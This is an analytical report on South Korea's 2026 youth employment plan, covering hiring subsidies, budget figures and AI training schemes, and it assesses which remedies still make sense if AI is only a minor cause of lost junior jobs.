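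In June the budget ministry linked industrial subsidies and loan rates to hiring, according to Asia Business Daily's *If You Hire More Young People, You Get More Subsidies*. Firms that break their hiring promises can lose the incentives, and an AI development programme will give extra points to applicants with good hiring records, according to Herald Economy. These measures partly serve Oh's aim of balancing support for technology with support for people, but they reward hiring and not training.

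On 13 August, five days before the Bank's note, the finance minister promised the next plan, as The Korea Times' *Gov't to announce details on job creation plan for youths* (2026) reported. The note therefore can't have prompted the plan, but the Bank's earlier finding did influence it. 김 reports that the finance ministry cited the 2025 figure of 98.6% as evidence that AI may be replacing junior work.

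The 18 million won goes to the young worker, at up to 750,000 won a month. Young people at large firms earn 1.21 million won a month more than those at small ones, so the payment could close about 60% of the gap for two years. *청년 취업 땐 지원금 최대 1800만원…지방 중기 月100만원 효과* (양, 2026) reports that the government puts the total gain at a small regional firm, including a savings scheme and a culture pass, at about 1 million won a month. The translated title of Money Today's *We'll help you earn an extra 100 thousand won a month* (2026) understates this amount by a factor of ten. The payment may draw workers to vacancies that small firms struggle to fill, but it gives a software company no direct reason to train a beginner.

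The plan aims for 200,000 jobs and 100,000 young entrepreneurs by 2030. Returning to the youth employment rate of May 2022 would have taken about 308,000 more jobs in May 2026. The plan's target would roughly cover that gap if every job went to someone under 30 and would not have existed otherwise, but that is unlikely. Half of the 200,000 jobs are in the public sector, and 김 writes that many of those are temporary, such as internships and jobs collecting unpaid taxes.

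김's headline describes 43 trillion won as spending on youth jobs, but that is the government's whole youth budget for 2027. It also pays for childcare, savings and housing, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils 2027 budget plan to support youths at different life stages* (2026). The labour ministry's youth employment budget is much smaller, rising from 2.14 trillion won to 3.20 trillion, according to Money Today's *Ministry of Employment and Labor Increases Youth Budget by 1 Trillion Won* (2026).

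Some of that money will be spent in line with the Bank's advice. The K-New Deal Academy, which offers practical experience at leading companies, will grow from 10,000 places to 50,000 at a cost of 489.5 billion won. The scheme closest to Oh's idea places people in companies to do real AI projects after they finish AI training. It has 14.5 billion won, less than half a percent of the youth employment budget, and room for 750 people, while the Job Leap Incentive will support 130,000.

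### Which remedies depend on AI being the cause?

| Remedy | Cause it presumes | If AI is a minor cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for training and mentoring | Firms train too few beginners | Still worthwhile |
| AI training in real jobs | Beginners lack experience of working with AI | The work experience still helps |
| Redesign junior jobs | AI has taken over routine tasks | Much less useful |
| Neutral taxes | Tax breaks encourage too much automation | Worthwhile, but does little for young people |
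| Lower replacement costs | Firms avoid hiring people they can't easily dismiss | The case is unchanged |
| Hiring subsidies | Demand for beginners is too low | Most useful in a temporary slump |
| Pay top-ups at small firms | Young people avoid low-paid vacancies | Still useful where firms have vacancies |

Mentoring is the safest choice because it addresses several causes of youth job losses. It gives beginners the experience that employers increasingly demand, and it replaces some of the feedback that juniors lost when senior colleagues began working from home.

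Helping young people find work sooner is also useful, whatever is keeping them out of work. According to Asia Business Daily's *One Additional Year of Youth Unemployment Leads to a 6.7% Drop*, the Bank found that young people who had gone one year without a job had a 66.1% chance of being in regular work five years later, compared with 56.2% for those who had gone three years without one. Some of that difference may be because people who search for longer had weaker prospects to begin with.

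If over-hiring caused most of the losses, the government should be wary of subsidising exposed industries to hire again, because it would be paying them to repeat the mistake. Its plan to train more than 300,000 specialists in AI, chips and other advanced or popular fields by 2030 also risks adding programmers to the competition for junior jobs that software firms have stopped offering. The October note warns that measures aimed only at the supply of workers will not be enough.
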